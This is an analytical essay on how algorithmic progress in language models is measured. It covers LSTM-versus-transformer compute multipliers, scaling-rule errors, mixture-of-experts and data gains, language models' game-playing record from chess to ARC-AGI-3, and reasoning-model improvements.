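Commentary that puts the total at about 20,000 relies on an earlier version of the paper. Epoch AI quotes over 20,000 for runs of 10^23 FLOP, and Forethought quotes 21,400 for the years 2017 to 2025. The drop to 3,360 is partly a correction and partly a result of the newer figure referring to smaller runs. With the newer figure, the two scale-dependent changes no longer appear to explain all of the progress. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger and corresponds to 2.8-fold progress a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with 2.1-fold for the newer figure.

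The multiplier also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. On the fitted lines, an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, while a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP using about 1/365 as much compute. Both correctly measure the transformer's advantage "at 2023 compute", though they differ by a factor of ten. The published total is consistent with the first calculation.

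A developer with a small budget would have seen much less of this progress. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring to hardware in a decade. Using the earlier version's numbers, Forethought calculates that the 21,400-fold gain shrinks to 155-fold when compute is held at 10^18 FLOP, and most of that still comes from the transformer.

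### Dividing compute between the model and its data

The gain from Hoffmann's rule also grows with training compute, though the architecture stays the same. The recommended sizes show where this gain comes from. At 10^19 FLOP, Kaplan's rule as Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct it gives a model with about 270 million parameters and 6 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann's scaling law gives almost the same sizes, 230 million parameters and 7 billion tokens. At 10^24 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. A developer who follows Kaplan's rule at that scale trains a model about 30 times too large on about 30 times too little text.

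Later studies traced the error to Kaplan's small experiments. His team had not counted the parameters that represent individual tokens, which make up a large share of a small model. They had also given runs of every length the same warm-up period, the phase at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Neither mistake mattered much at the sizes they tested.

This gain is an odd kind of algorithmic progress because it measures how much compute a mistake wastes. It keeps growing with scale only if developers keep making the mistake. The formula gives a gain of about 130-fold at 10^26 FLOP, but a laboratory would presumably have noticed the mistake before training at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues also note that for many models nobody outside the laboratory knows which rule the developers followed, so the 3.7-fold gain in 2023 depends on an assumption about those rules that may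 be wrong.

### Is the mixture-of-experts gain fixed?

A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so it can have far more parameters than an ordinary "dense" transformer without doing more arithmetic per token.

Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant gain of at most 2x. They did not test it, because the routing is hard to get working in very small models. Of the studies they rely on, one found a gain slightly below 2x, another found a substantially smaller gain, and a third found that dense models needed about twice the compute to perform as well. A further study found a larger gain, but it did not compare the two designs at equal compute. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, raises the estimate to perhaps 3x because a commenter told him that DeepSeek-V3 used refinements the older studies lacked.

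Forethought cites two later scaling studies that both find the gain rising with compute but disagree about its size. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates can't lie on the same rising curve, because the larger gain is at the smaller amount of compute.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives a range of 7 to 11. The 7 comes from a mixture-of-experts model that trained about seven times faster than a dense model doing the same arithmetic per token. The 11 is the number of chip-hours Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model divided by the number DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. It is much weaker evidence because the companies used different chips and DeepSeek had made several other improvements.

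The gain from mixture-of-experts seems more likely to grow with compute in recent designs than in early ones, because researchers have since learned to increase the number of experts as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues accept that the gain from this newer practice may depend on scale, but they leave it out because it falls after 2023. If the 7-fold estimate is right for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their total rises from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%.

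### Changes that hurt small models

Some changes may help only above a certain model size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested several changes on a copy of GPT-2 at two sizes, about 50 million and about 110 million parameters, always training for 50,000 steps.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention step share data to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
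| Sparse attention (each token is compared with only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The paper classifies the two attention changes as compute-dependent because they harmed the small model but did almost no harm to the larger one. It classifies the other changes as compute-independent because they helped at both sizes. But the combined gain from those other changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so on these numbers they also depend on scale, in the opposite direction from the attention changes.

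Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend either way. The sparse-attention result is also inconsistent with the paper's definition of gain. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline after the same number of steps, which should have produced a gain above 1.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary of the paper he co-authored, Josephson (2025) estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He acknowledges that the classification relied partly on the literature. If a technique appeared only in the largest models, for instance, the team took this as a sign that it needed scale. This is weak evidence, because developers may adopt a technique in large models for other reasons. Multi-query attention, for example, barely changes the compute needed for training, and its main benefit is making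 finished models much faster to run.

The paper's estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer has a better basis, because it comes from the translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced the design. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and matched or beat a competing model that used 7.7 × 10^19. The larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 and performed about as well as a group of models that together used 1.2 × 10^21. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a somewhat higher 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels. The comparison is a useful check because the translation systems were far larger than the models in their experiments.

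### The same models, measured against different references

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows with a simple example how the choice of reference affects measured progress. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then only build larger ones, a forecaster who measures against the LSTM still records another tenfold gain by 2025, or about 39% a year.

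This is why the series of mixture-of-experts models in the previous section improves by about 63% a year against the LSTM and 0% against a dense transformer. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. With the rounded exponents, that growth alone increases the transformer's advantage by 48% a year if it is applied to the LSTM's compute, and by 73% if it is applied to the transformer's. The published 63% is between these two figures.

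The right reference for a forecast is the algorithm whose scaling curve the forecast uses. The transformer's scaling curve already includes its growing advantage over the LSTM, so a forecaster who projects future models along that curve and then adds 63% a year for better algorithms counts the same improvement twice.

### How far to trust the exponents

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM at small scale is reasonably well supported. The size of the gain in 2023 is much less certain, because it depends on a small difference between two slopes. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the slopes only to results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, and their LSTM runs ended at around 10^17. They therefore estimated the LSTM's exponent from roughly one order of magnitude of compute and extrapolated it across five more. Even the 29-fold gain in the second row of the earlier table requires extrapolating to an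 LSTM larger than any they trained. Epoch AI adds that the way gains depend on scale might itself change with scale.

They tested how the total gain changes if the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. When they held performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed only the slope, the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the equation alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first test is fairer, because the second also changes the equation's losses at the scales they measured, but even the first test's range spans a factor of 74. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

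The statistical error on the exponents is at most 0.001, but it covers only the scatter of points around the line. Tuning could matter more, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens. Longer passages might widen the gap, because an LSTM would have to carry information through more updates.

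Exponents also vary between studies of the same architecture. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from another study that used the same tokenizer, but Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer. The gap between 0.093 and 0.154 is more than twice the gap between the transformer and the LSTM. Exponents are therefore meaningfully comparable only within one set of experiments.

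Earlier research is mixed. Studies by Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Bansal and colleagues in 2022 found that exponents changed little between architectures or optimisers, and much theoretical work attributes the exponent mainly to the data. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech audio, so the new result has one precedent, though in a different kind of data. The new result still lacks a replication with text at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP, where the lines predict a gain in the hundreds and a mistake would be obvious.

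### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one dataset, so their experiments can't show how much of the historical gain came from better text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this directly by combining published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. It trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

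This fits the LSTM experiments better than it first appears to, because Patel and Han's comparison leaves out the two changes that account for most of Gundlach and colleagues' total. Every recipe they compared was a transformer, and they searched for the best model size at each budget. Both studies find that the remaining, smaller improvements add little.

Multiplying the two gains would give a 44-fold gain, but the newest data and the newest recipe together produced 1.57-fold progress a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because the benchmark scores were close to the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect, but effects that add up in benchmark points evidently don't have to multiply in compute.

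Data gains may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters more for small models, which have little capacity, than for large ones, which can absorb a lot of poor text and still benefit from the rest. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt at high compute, where no filtering at all worked best. If so, the 12-fold gain would be smaller in a frontier model. But Epoch AI notes, in favour of the data explanation, that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. A gain that depends on more compute can't easily explain that improvement.

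### Looking for a steeper slope in finished models

Another approach is to look for a change of slope in models that companies have already released. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many test results into one capability score and relates it to training compute F:

capability = k × log F + b

Its main analysis assumes that better algorithms raise b without changing the slope k. All models then gain the same number of points, and the compute saving is the same at every size. An appendix considers the case where progress raises k instead. Both the gain in points and the compute saving then grow with training compute. If k rises from k₁ to k₂, the saving grows in proportion to F^(k₂/k₁ − 1), the same form as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

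Testing this requires leading models of similar age trained with very different amounts of compute, and the paper had too few. It could estimate the slope, k, for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The slope was 0.18 for the first family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The newest family has the flattest slope, the opposite of what steeper scaling would produce, though with so few models this may mean nothing. The paper does not explain the result.

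### Prediction loss and the capability profile

Almost all of these results measure only prediction loss, so they don't show whether the gain is the same for every task. The two loss lines would look the same whether the transformer went through the LSTM's capability profiles with a growing compute advantage or produced profiles that no LSTM would ever have.

Lower loss may not always mean greater ability. At 10^19 FLOP, the NeoX training recipe scored worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on Patel and Han's benchmarks but predicted unseen educational text better. They think noise in the benchmarks may be responsible. They also found that training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, gave worse results than training on a much smaller set of ordinary web pages. Their benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in plain English, and they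 expect that coding tests would have given very different gains.

The matching test from the previous section could settle this for an LSTM and a transformer with the same loss. According to the fitted lines, an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP should reach the same loss as a transformer trained with less than a tenth as much, so the experiment would take little compute. But models this small can do very little besides predict text, and comparing the two on demanding tasks would require LSTMs far larger than those in these experiments.

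## What language models did and did not do for game playing

Games allow a fuller comparison of two paradigms than prediction loss does, because the best game-playing systems of the older paradigm are well documented and anyone can have a language model play a chess engine.

### Two histories side by side

In 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game on about 38 days' worth of play, and DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of the games. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move.

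AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while AlphaZero, in 2017, used only self-play. Sereda recounts in *LLMs and path autonomy* that after four hours of training, AlphaZero had a higher rating than Stockfish 8, then a leading chess engine. Two years later, MuZero matched AlphaZero without being given the rules.

Language models developed over almost the same years, with little exchange between the two lines of work.

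| Year | Reinforcement learning and search | Text pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
| 2017 | AlphaZero overtakes Stockfish 8 at chess | |
| 2018 | OpenAI Five loses to professional teams at the video game Dota 2 | GPT-1 sets records on 9 of 12 language tests |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five beats the Dota 2 world champions; AlphaStar reaches the top league at StarCraft II | GPT-2 scores 11.5 on French-to-English translation and answers 4.1% of a set of search-engine questions |
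| 2020 | Agent57 passes the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set | GPT-3 scores 39.2 on the same translation test and answers 29.9% of the questions |
| 2022 | DeepNash reaches expert level at the board game Stratego | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | | GPT-4 scores 86.4% on an exam in 57 subjects, where GPT-3 had scored 43.9% |

The translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-3's 39.2 from French into English beat the previous best of 35.0 from a system trained specifically to translate. But from English into French, GPT-3 scored 32.6 and the best specialised system scored 45.6. So in 2020 specialised systems were still better at some language tasks too. But one model could now translate, answer questions and write with only a few examples in its prompt. People who tried to tell its short news articles from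 human ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The game-playing systems also had reliable scaling curves. Andy Jones showed this in 2021 with AlphaZero-style agents for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He measured strength in Elo, a rating system in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. Over the main part of the curve, each tenfold increase in training compute added roughly 500 points, until the agents played perfectly. In 2022, Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similarly regular scaling for Connect Four and Pentago, with nearly the same exponents for both games.

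Each of these curves, however, describes only one game. Using ten times as much compute to train a Hex agent does not improve its chess, so a developer who wanted good play at 50 games had to divide the compute among 50 training runs. A language model has one training run and one capability profile, which makes it hard to compare with a collection of specialists.

### Chess, Go and Connect Four

The Spectator recalled in 2025 that ChatGPT's early chess was mostly elementary blunders and illegal moves. In Saplin's first tests, no chat model could reliably beat an opponent that chose its moves at random. Stockfish beat the same opponent every time, in 32 moves on average, and still dominated when he allowed it a tenth of a millisecond.

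*LLM Chess* (2025) repeated this kind of test with more than 50 models. Many leading models struggled to finish their games or to win consistently against the random player, while models trained to reason at length did clearly better. The strongest reasoning models then played an engine with adjustable skill and received Elo ratings based on those games.

Such ratings are hard to compare because each depends on the opponents and the set-up. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a web compilation of other people's figures, lists OpenAI's o3 at 758 on its low reasoning setting and Stockfish 17.1 at 3,653. It also gives former world champion Magnus Carlsen's estimate of about 1,200 for o3. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led a more recent leaderboard in April 2026 with 1,869. Even if these scales differ by several hundred points, Stockfish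 would win practically every game against these models.

The same compilation gives about 1,800 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting. It was far weaker than o3 at almost everything else. Its advantage at chess probably came from the format, since a user could give it the written record of a game and ask for the next move, which is how chess appears in its training text. If so, a low chess score may partly reflect how testers ask for moves.

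Epoch AI (2025) tests models on individual chess positions instead of long games. Each position is given in text notation and has a single best move according to Stockfish. In December 2025, no frontier model found more than 40% of these moves.

Taylor Gordon Lunt (2025), in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, compared four generations of OpenAI models with people. His pilot included chess, Go on a small 9×9 board, Connect Four, and an invented variant of each. Six players met once in every game: the four models, a random player, and a team of five novices who took turns. On each move the model received the rules, the earlier positions and a list of legal moves. These are the scores out of five:

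| Game | Random | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Chess variant | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Go (9×9) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Go variant | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Connect Four | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Connect Four variant | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were no better than random at Go, and GPT-5 lost to beginners at chess and Go but won at Connect Four. Lunt interprets this as progress in "shallow thinking" without much progress in the deep search that complex games require. Each pair of players met only once per game, which is too little evidence for that conclusion. GPT-5 also scored 2.5 points higher than GPT-4.1 at chess, one of the most complex games in the set, which is hard to reconcile with Lunt's interpretation.

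### Video games with and without help

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models on six video games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush are tile puzzles, and Super Mario Bros. is a running and jumping game. In Ace Attorney, the player looks for contradictions in courtroom testimony.

The models first played from screenshots, and 60% of these runs beat random play. Then the testers added a harness, software that sits between the model and the game. For the grid games, it turned the screen into a text table of objects and coordinates. It also kept a record of recent moves and had o3 write down lessons from them. With the harness, 86.7% of runs beat random play.

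| Player | Sokoban | Tetris | Candy Crush | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 10.2 | 116.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with harness | 0 | 14.0 | 147.3 | 0 |
| o3 without harness | 2 | 31 | 106 | 8 |
| o3 with harness | 8 | 42 | 647 | 16 |

GPT-4o could write and translate well, but it solved nothing in Sokoban and played Tetris little better than chance, even when given the board as text. o3, released five months after that version of GPT-4o, did far better on all four games tested. Most of the o3 scores come from single runs because the tests were expensive, but its leads over GPT-4o in Tetris and Candy Crush are large.

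The benchmark's designers also compared models' game rankings with their results on other tests. Rankings on Ace Attorney tracked language scores, while those on Sokoban tracked mathematics and coding scores. If this plausible pattern holds, "games" is too broad a category for forecasting. But the regression behind it fits five weights and a constant to only eight models, so even a close fit is weak evidence for the pattern.

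Language models can now also finish longer adventure games. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game that takes people dozens of hours. Pokémon doesn't advance until the player enters a command, so a slow model loses nothing by thinking, whereas StarCraft and Dota run in real time.

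### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out a game it has never seen. Chollet (2026) describes it as a set of abstract, turn-based environments without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The games use no language and need no outside knowledge. The score depends on both solving the levels and taking few actions.

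People can solve every environment, while frontier systems scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had 0.50% in the revised results. Later models changed the picture within six months:

| Model, in order of release | Official harness | With the developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
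| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 recorded attempts published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. In one common failure, a model correctly saw what a single action did but built a false theory of the whole game around it. Noqta, a company blog, gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and for GPT-5.6 Sol on the official harness.

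The official harness, now called Standard, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI argued in July that this understated GPT-5.6 Sol's performance, and ran the games with two of its own features, one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and one that compresses long conversations. The Decoder reported the resulting score of 38.3%. OpenAI claims a tripling in its title, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, told the outlet that different settings raise a potential "parity issue" but that he accepts them if developers report settings and cost clearly.

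ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features. At full reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%, respectively. For this model, keeping track of earlier moves evidently helped more than additional reasoning about the next one. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the top score, 99.9%, depends on proprietary software. This is a fair objection to comparing that score with rivals' scores, but Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness that was used for the near-zero scores in March.

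With its memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. They also have no opponent, so a player who understands the rules can plan without predicting anyone else's moves. Developers can practise on the public games, and some of the rise may come from training for this kind of puzzle.

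### Matching a language model with an old engine

In an informal test in June 2025, Robert Caruso, an engineer at Citrix, had ChatGPT play *Video Chess*, a 1979 cartridge for the Atari 2600, in an emulator. The cartridge can't process text and runs on a console with 128 bytes of memory, but Caruso reported that ChatGPT lost to it badly at the beginner level.

It was a single informal match, but the formal results support the same conclusion. An old chess program that plays as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro would score zero at translation, so no single compute multiplier relates the two designs on both tasks. The compute-equivalent gain of text pretraining over self-play is far below one on chess, and it is undefined on translation because no amount of chess self-play would teach a program to translate.

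This conclusion does not explain why language models play badly. The cause matters for forecasts because the profile could change quickly if it is easy to remove.

Language models have had at least some training on chess. A 2023 OpenAI paper on supervising stronger models with weaker ones mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included written chess games between players rated 1,800 or higher. But such games were surely a tiny part of the data, and the model learned to predict moves without any reward for winning. Training on the right experience clearly helps a lot. *LMGAME-BENCH* reports that training a 7-billion-parameter language model on a simplified Tetris raised its score from 9.0 to 49.5, and that training on Sokoban raised the score on a small Sokoban board from 11.3 to 24.2.

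Lunt's invented games complicate this explanation. GPT-5 did as well on the variants as on the classics, although it can't have seen the variants in training. Familiarity with text about a game seems to help GPT-5 little in playing it, at least beyond the openings.

Language models' slow output can explain why they trail the best engines, but not why they have lost to novices and to a machine from the 1970s. AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of positions a second, while a language model writes perhaps a hundred words in that time. Search greatly improves play. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero, a self-play successor of AlphaGo, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network chose moves directly. But Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search in Hex, so a better-trained network can make up for slowness.

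Poor visual input lowered o4-mini's Sokoban score, which rose from 1.3 to 5.3 when the model read the board as text. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, which lack long reasoning, scored zero either way. The problem rarely arises in chess because testers usually supply the position as text.

Training OpenAI Five took about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 a year later, and all of it went into one game. The system played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. Since then, no laboratory is known to have used anything close to a frontier language model's training compute on board games. Laboratories had little reason to, because their programs already beat the best people at Go and chess. This would explain why the record for games looks flat after 2019. If so, the flat record reflects low investment as much as it reflects the algorithms.

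### Transformers trained on chess

Separating the architecture from the training method settles part of the dispute. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 10 million chess games. The chess engine Stockfish had estimated the value of each legal move in the games' positions, producing about 15 billion estimates. The trained network picked the move with the highest predicted value in each position, without search. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster strength.

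That network uses the same basic architecture as GPT-3 and is hundreds of times smaller, so the transformer architecture doesn't prevent strong chess. GPT-style models lack the training signal, which in this case came from the old paradigm because Stockfish supplied every label. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn an engine's judgement, but not that it would have learned good chess from ordinary text.

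Architecture also makes a difference within chess, but a smaller one. Wizwand's *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament 200 games per pair (test)* lists networks that choose moves without search. It rates a convolutional network from the open-source Leela project at 2,168 Elo and the project's newer transformer at 2,466. The 270-million-parameter transformer is rated 2,299, 600 points below its rating against people, which again shows how much Elo depends on the pool of opponents. A version with only 9 million parameters reaches 2,044.

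In 2022, DeepMind trained a single transformer, Gato, on text, images, robot control data and recordings of expert agents playing games. On more than 450 of 604 control tasks, it reached at least half of the expert's score. Gato was mediocre at both writing and playing games by the standards of specialists, but it could do both because DeepMind had trained it on both.

The claim that language models improved AI's language abilities far more than its game playing is a comparison of two training methods, prediction of human text and self-play with search. It is wrong if read as a claim about transformers.

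### Cicero, and models that write the engine

Diplomacy is the main game in which a language model helped set a new standard. Seven players negotiate in private messages and then move at the same time, so they need allies and must judge whose promises to trust. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. Its average score was about twice theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

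Cicero combined a planning component with a language model. The planning component predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation, and searched for a good move in response. It was trained partly through self-play, with a constraint that kept its predictions close to human behaviour. The language model, which had 2.7 billion parameters, then wrote messages that fitted the chosen plan, and filters discarded messages that contradicted the plan or made no sense.

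Cicero needed its language model to negotiate, but the gain came in the part of the game that consists of language. In the version of Diplomacy without messages, Diplodocus, a related Meta agent with no language model, finished first in a tournament with 62 people. Cicero therefore fits the uneven profile better than it might seem to.

Language models can also help play games by writing code. In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model turn a game's written rules into a Python program, then ran a conventional tree search on that program. In nine of ten games, some of them newly invented, this method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

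The same approach has spread on ARC-AGI-3, where systems are not given the rules. In one set-up with a code interpreter, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added combat rules and a model of the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system that can build and test a program that simulates the game before it plans. Tycho scored 100% on the public games for $2,986, a result ARC Prize has not verified. The winner of a mid-2026 contest, described by ARC Prize (2026), used only a small open model that plays by writing and running Python.

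A tester has to decide whether to credit a language model with the skill of a program it uses to play. If the model calls Stockfish, its chess rating jumps above 3,600, but the skill is still Stockfish's. If it writes its own search, the skill comes from its ability to program, which text pretraining improved enormously. Progress in language and code then carries over to games, though playing takes more computation. This works best when a short program can capture the rules. No short program can capture StarCraft's rules, and the program would also have to run fast enough to keep up with the game.

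### Where the claim holds

From 2018 to 2023, text pretraining greatly improved language ability but barely improved game playing. Language models went from clumsy translation to expert-level exams, but most could hardly beat a chess player that chose moves at random. The strongest exception, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played like a decent club player. Game programs also advanced in those years, at Stratego for example, but through self-play and search rather than text pretraining.

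Language models got better at games from late 2024, when developers began to train them to reason at length. Between GPT-4o and o3, Tetris scores tripled and the number of Sokoban levels solved rose from zero to several. By September 2026 language models could clearly handle unfamiliar turn-based puzzles, as Astra completed almost every ARC-AGI-3 level in fewer moves than a typical person. Self-play, the older paradigm, has no comparable result, because a self-play agent starts each new game by moving at random and needs an enormous amount of practice.

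The highest-rated language model at chess in April 2026 was still far weaker than any serious engine. That rating predates Astra, which may well do better. No published result appears to show a language model playing fast games such as StarCraft and Dota near the level that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five reached in 2019.

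## Training methods whose gains differ between tasks

Language models and game programs belong to different paradigms, so unsurprisingly no single multiplier relates them. Advances within language models are a fairer test of the method, because forecasters mostly apply it there. The largest recent advance is the reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024.

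To make a reasoning model, a developer trains an ordinary language model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes solutions like the successful ones more likely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 512 problems per step with 16 attempts at each. A program can check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems, but a short story has no answer to check.

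### The tenfold estimate

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, a conventional model, would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute.

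They did the same for MATH level 5, a set of school competition problems, and for OTIS Mock AIME, a mock mathematics contest. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can think at length. The Claude gains ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute, so the extra compute explains very little of these gains.

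The gain varies even among these three tests. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH. Some of this variation must be noise, because each curve is based on so few models.

Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows which conventional model each reasoning model started from. The fitted curve also includes the effect of every other improvement OpenAI made to pretraining between GPT models. This overstates the effect of extra compute, so the estimate may be too low.

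### Tasks that barely improved

Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their conventional counterparts on every benchmark for which Epoch AI had scores for both. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models did little better on GeoBench, where a model guesses a photograph's location, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and text editing from GPT-4o to o1-preview, an early version of o1.

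The tenfold estimate implies that GPT-4o with ten times its pretraining compute would match o1 on science questions. That larger model would presumably also write better and identify more accurately where photographs were taken, since more pretraining tends to help with most tasks. If so, o1's gain over GPT-4o depends on the task, and no amount of pretraining would have given GPT-4o the same capability profile.

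The obvious explanation for the uneven gains is that developers can train most easily on tasks with checkable answers. This fits the results in mathematics and fiction, but not those on AidanBench, which asks for many creative answers to open-ended questions. There, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a conventional model that has a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute. Reasoning models also do better on VPCT, a visual test, so the use of images can't by itself explain the GeoBench result. Factual recall should gain little from reasoning, because thinking for longer can't supply a fact the model never learned.

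Benchmarks over-represent tasks with short, checkable answers, so the share of real work that barely benefits from reasoning could be much larger than 10%.

### Training against longer thinking

A reasoning model also uses more computation each time it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg estimated the effect of longer thinking by dividing the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it. They found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 would be the product of a factor of roughly 3 from each.

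Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that this gives training too much credit, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes longer answers even with extended thinking switched off. He plotted its scores at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens it wrote, and drew a line through them. The line gives the score that the reasoning model would get with answers as short as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord attributed the difference at that length to training and the rest of the improvement to longer thinking:

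| Test | Points from training | Points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

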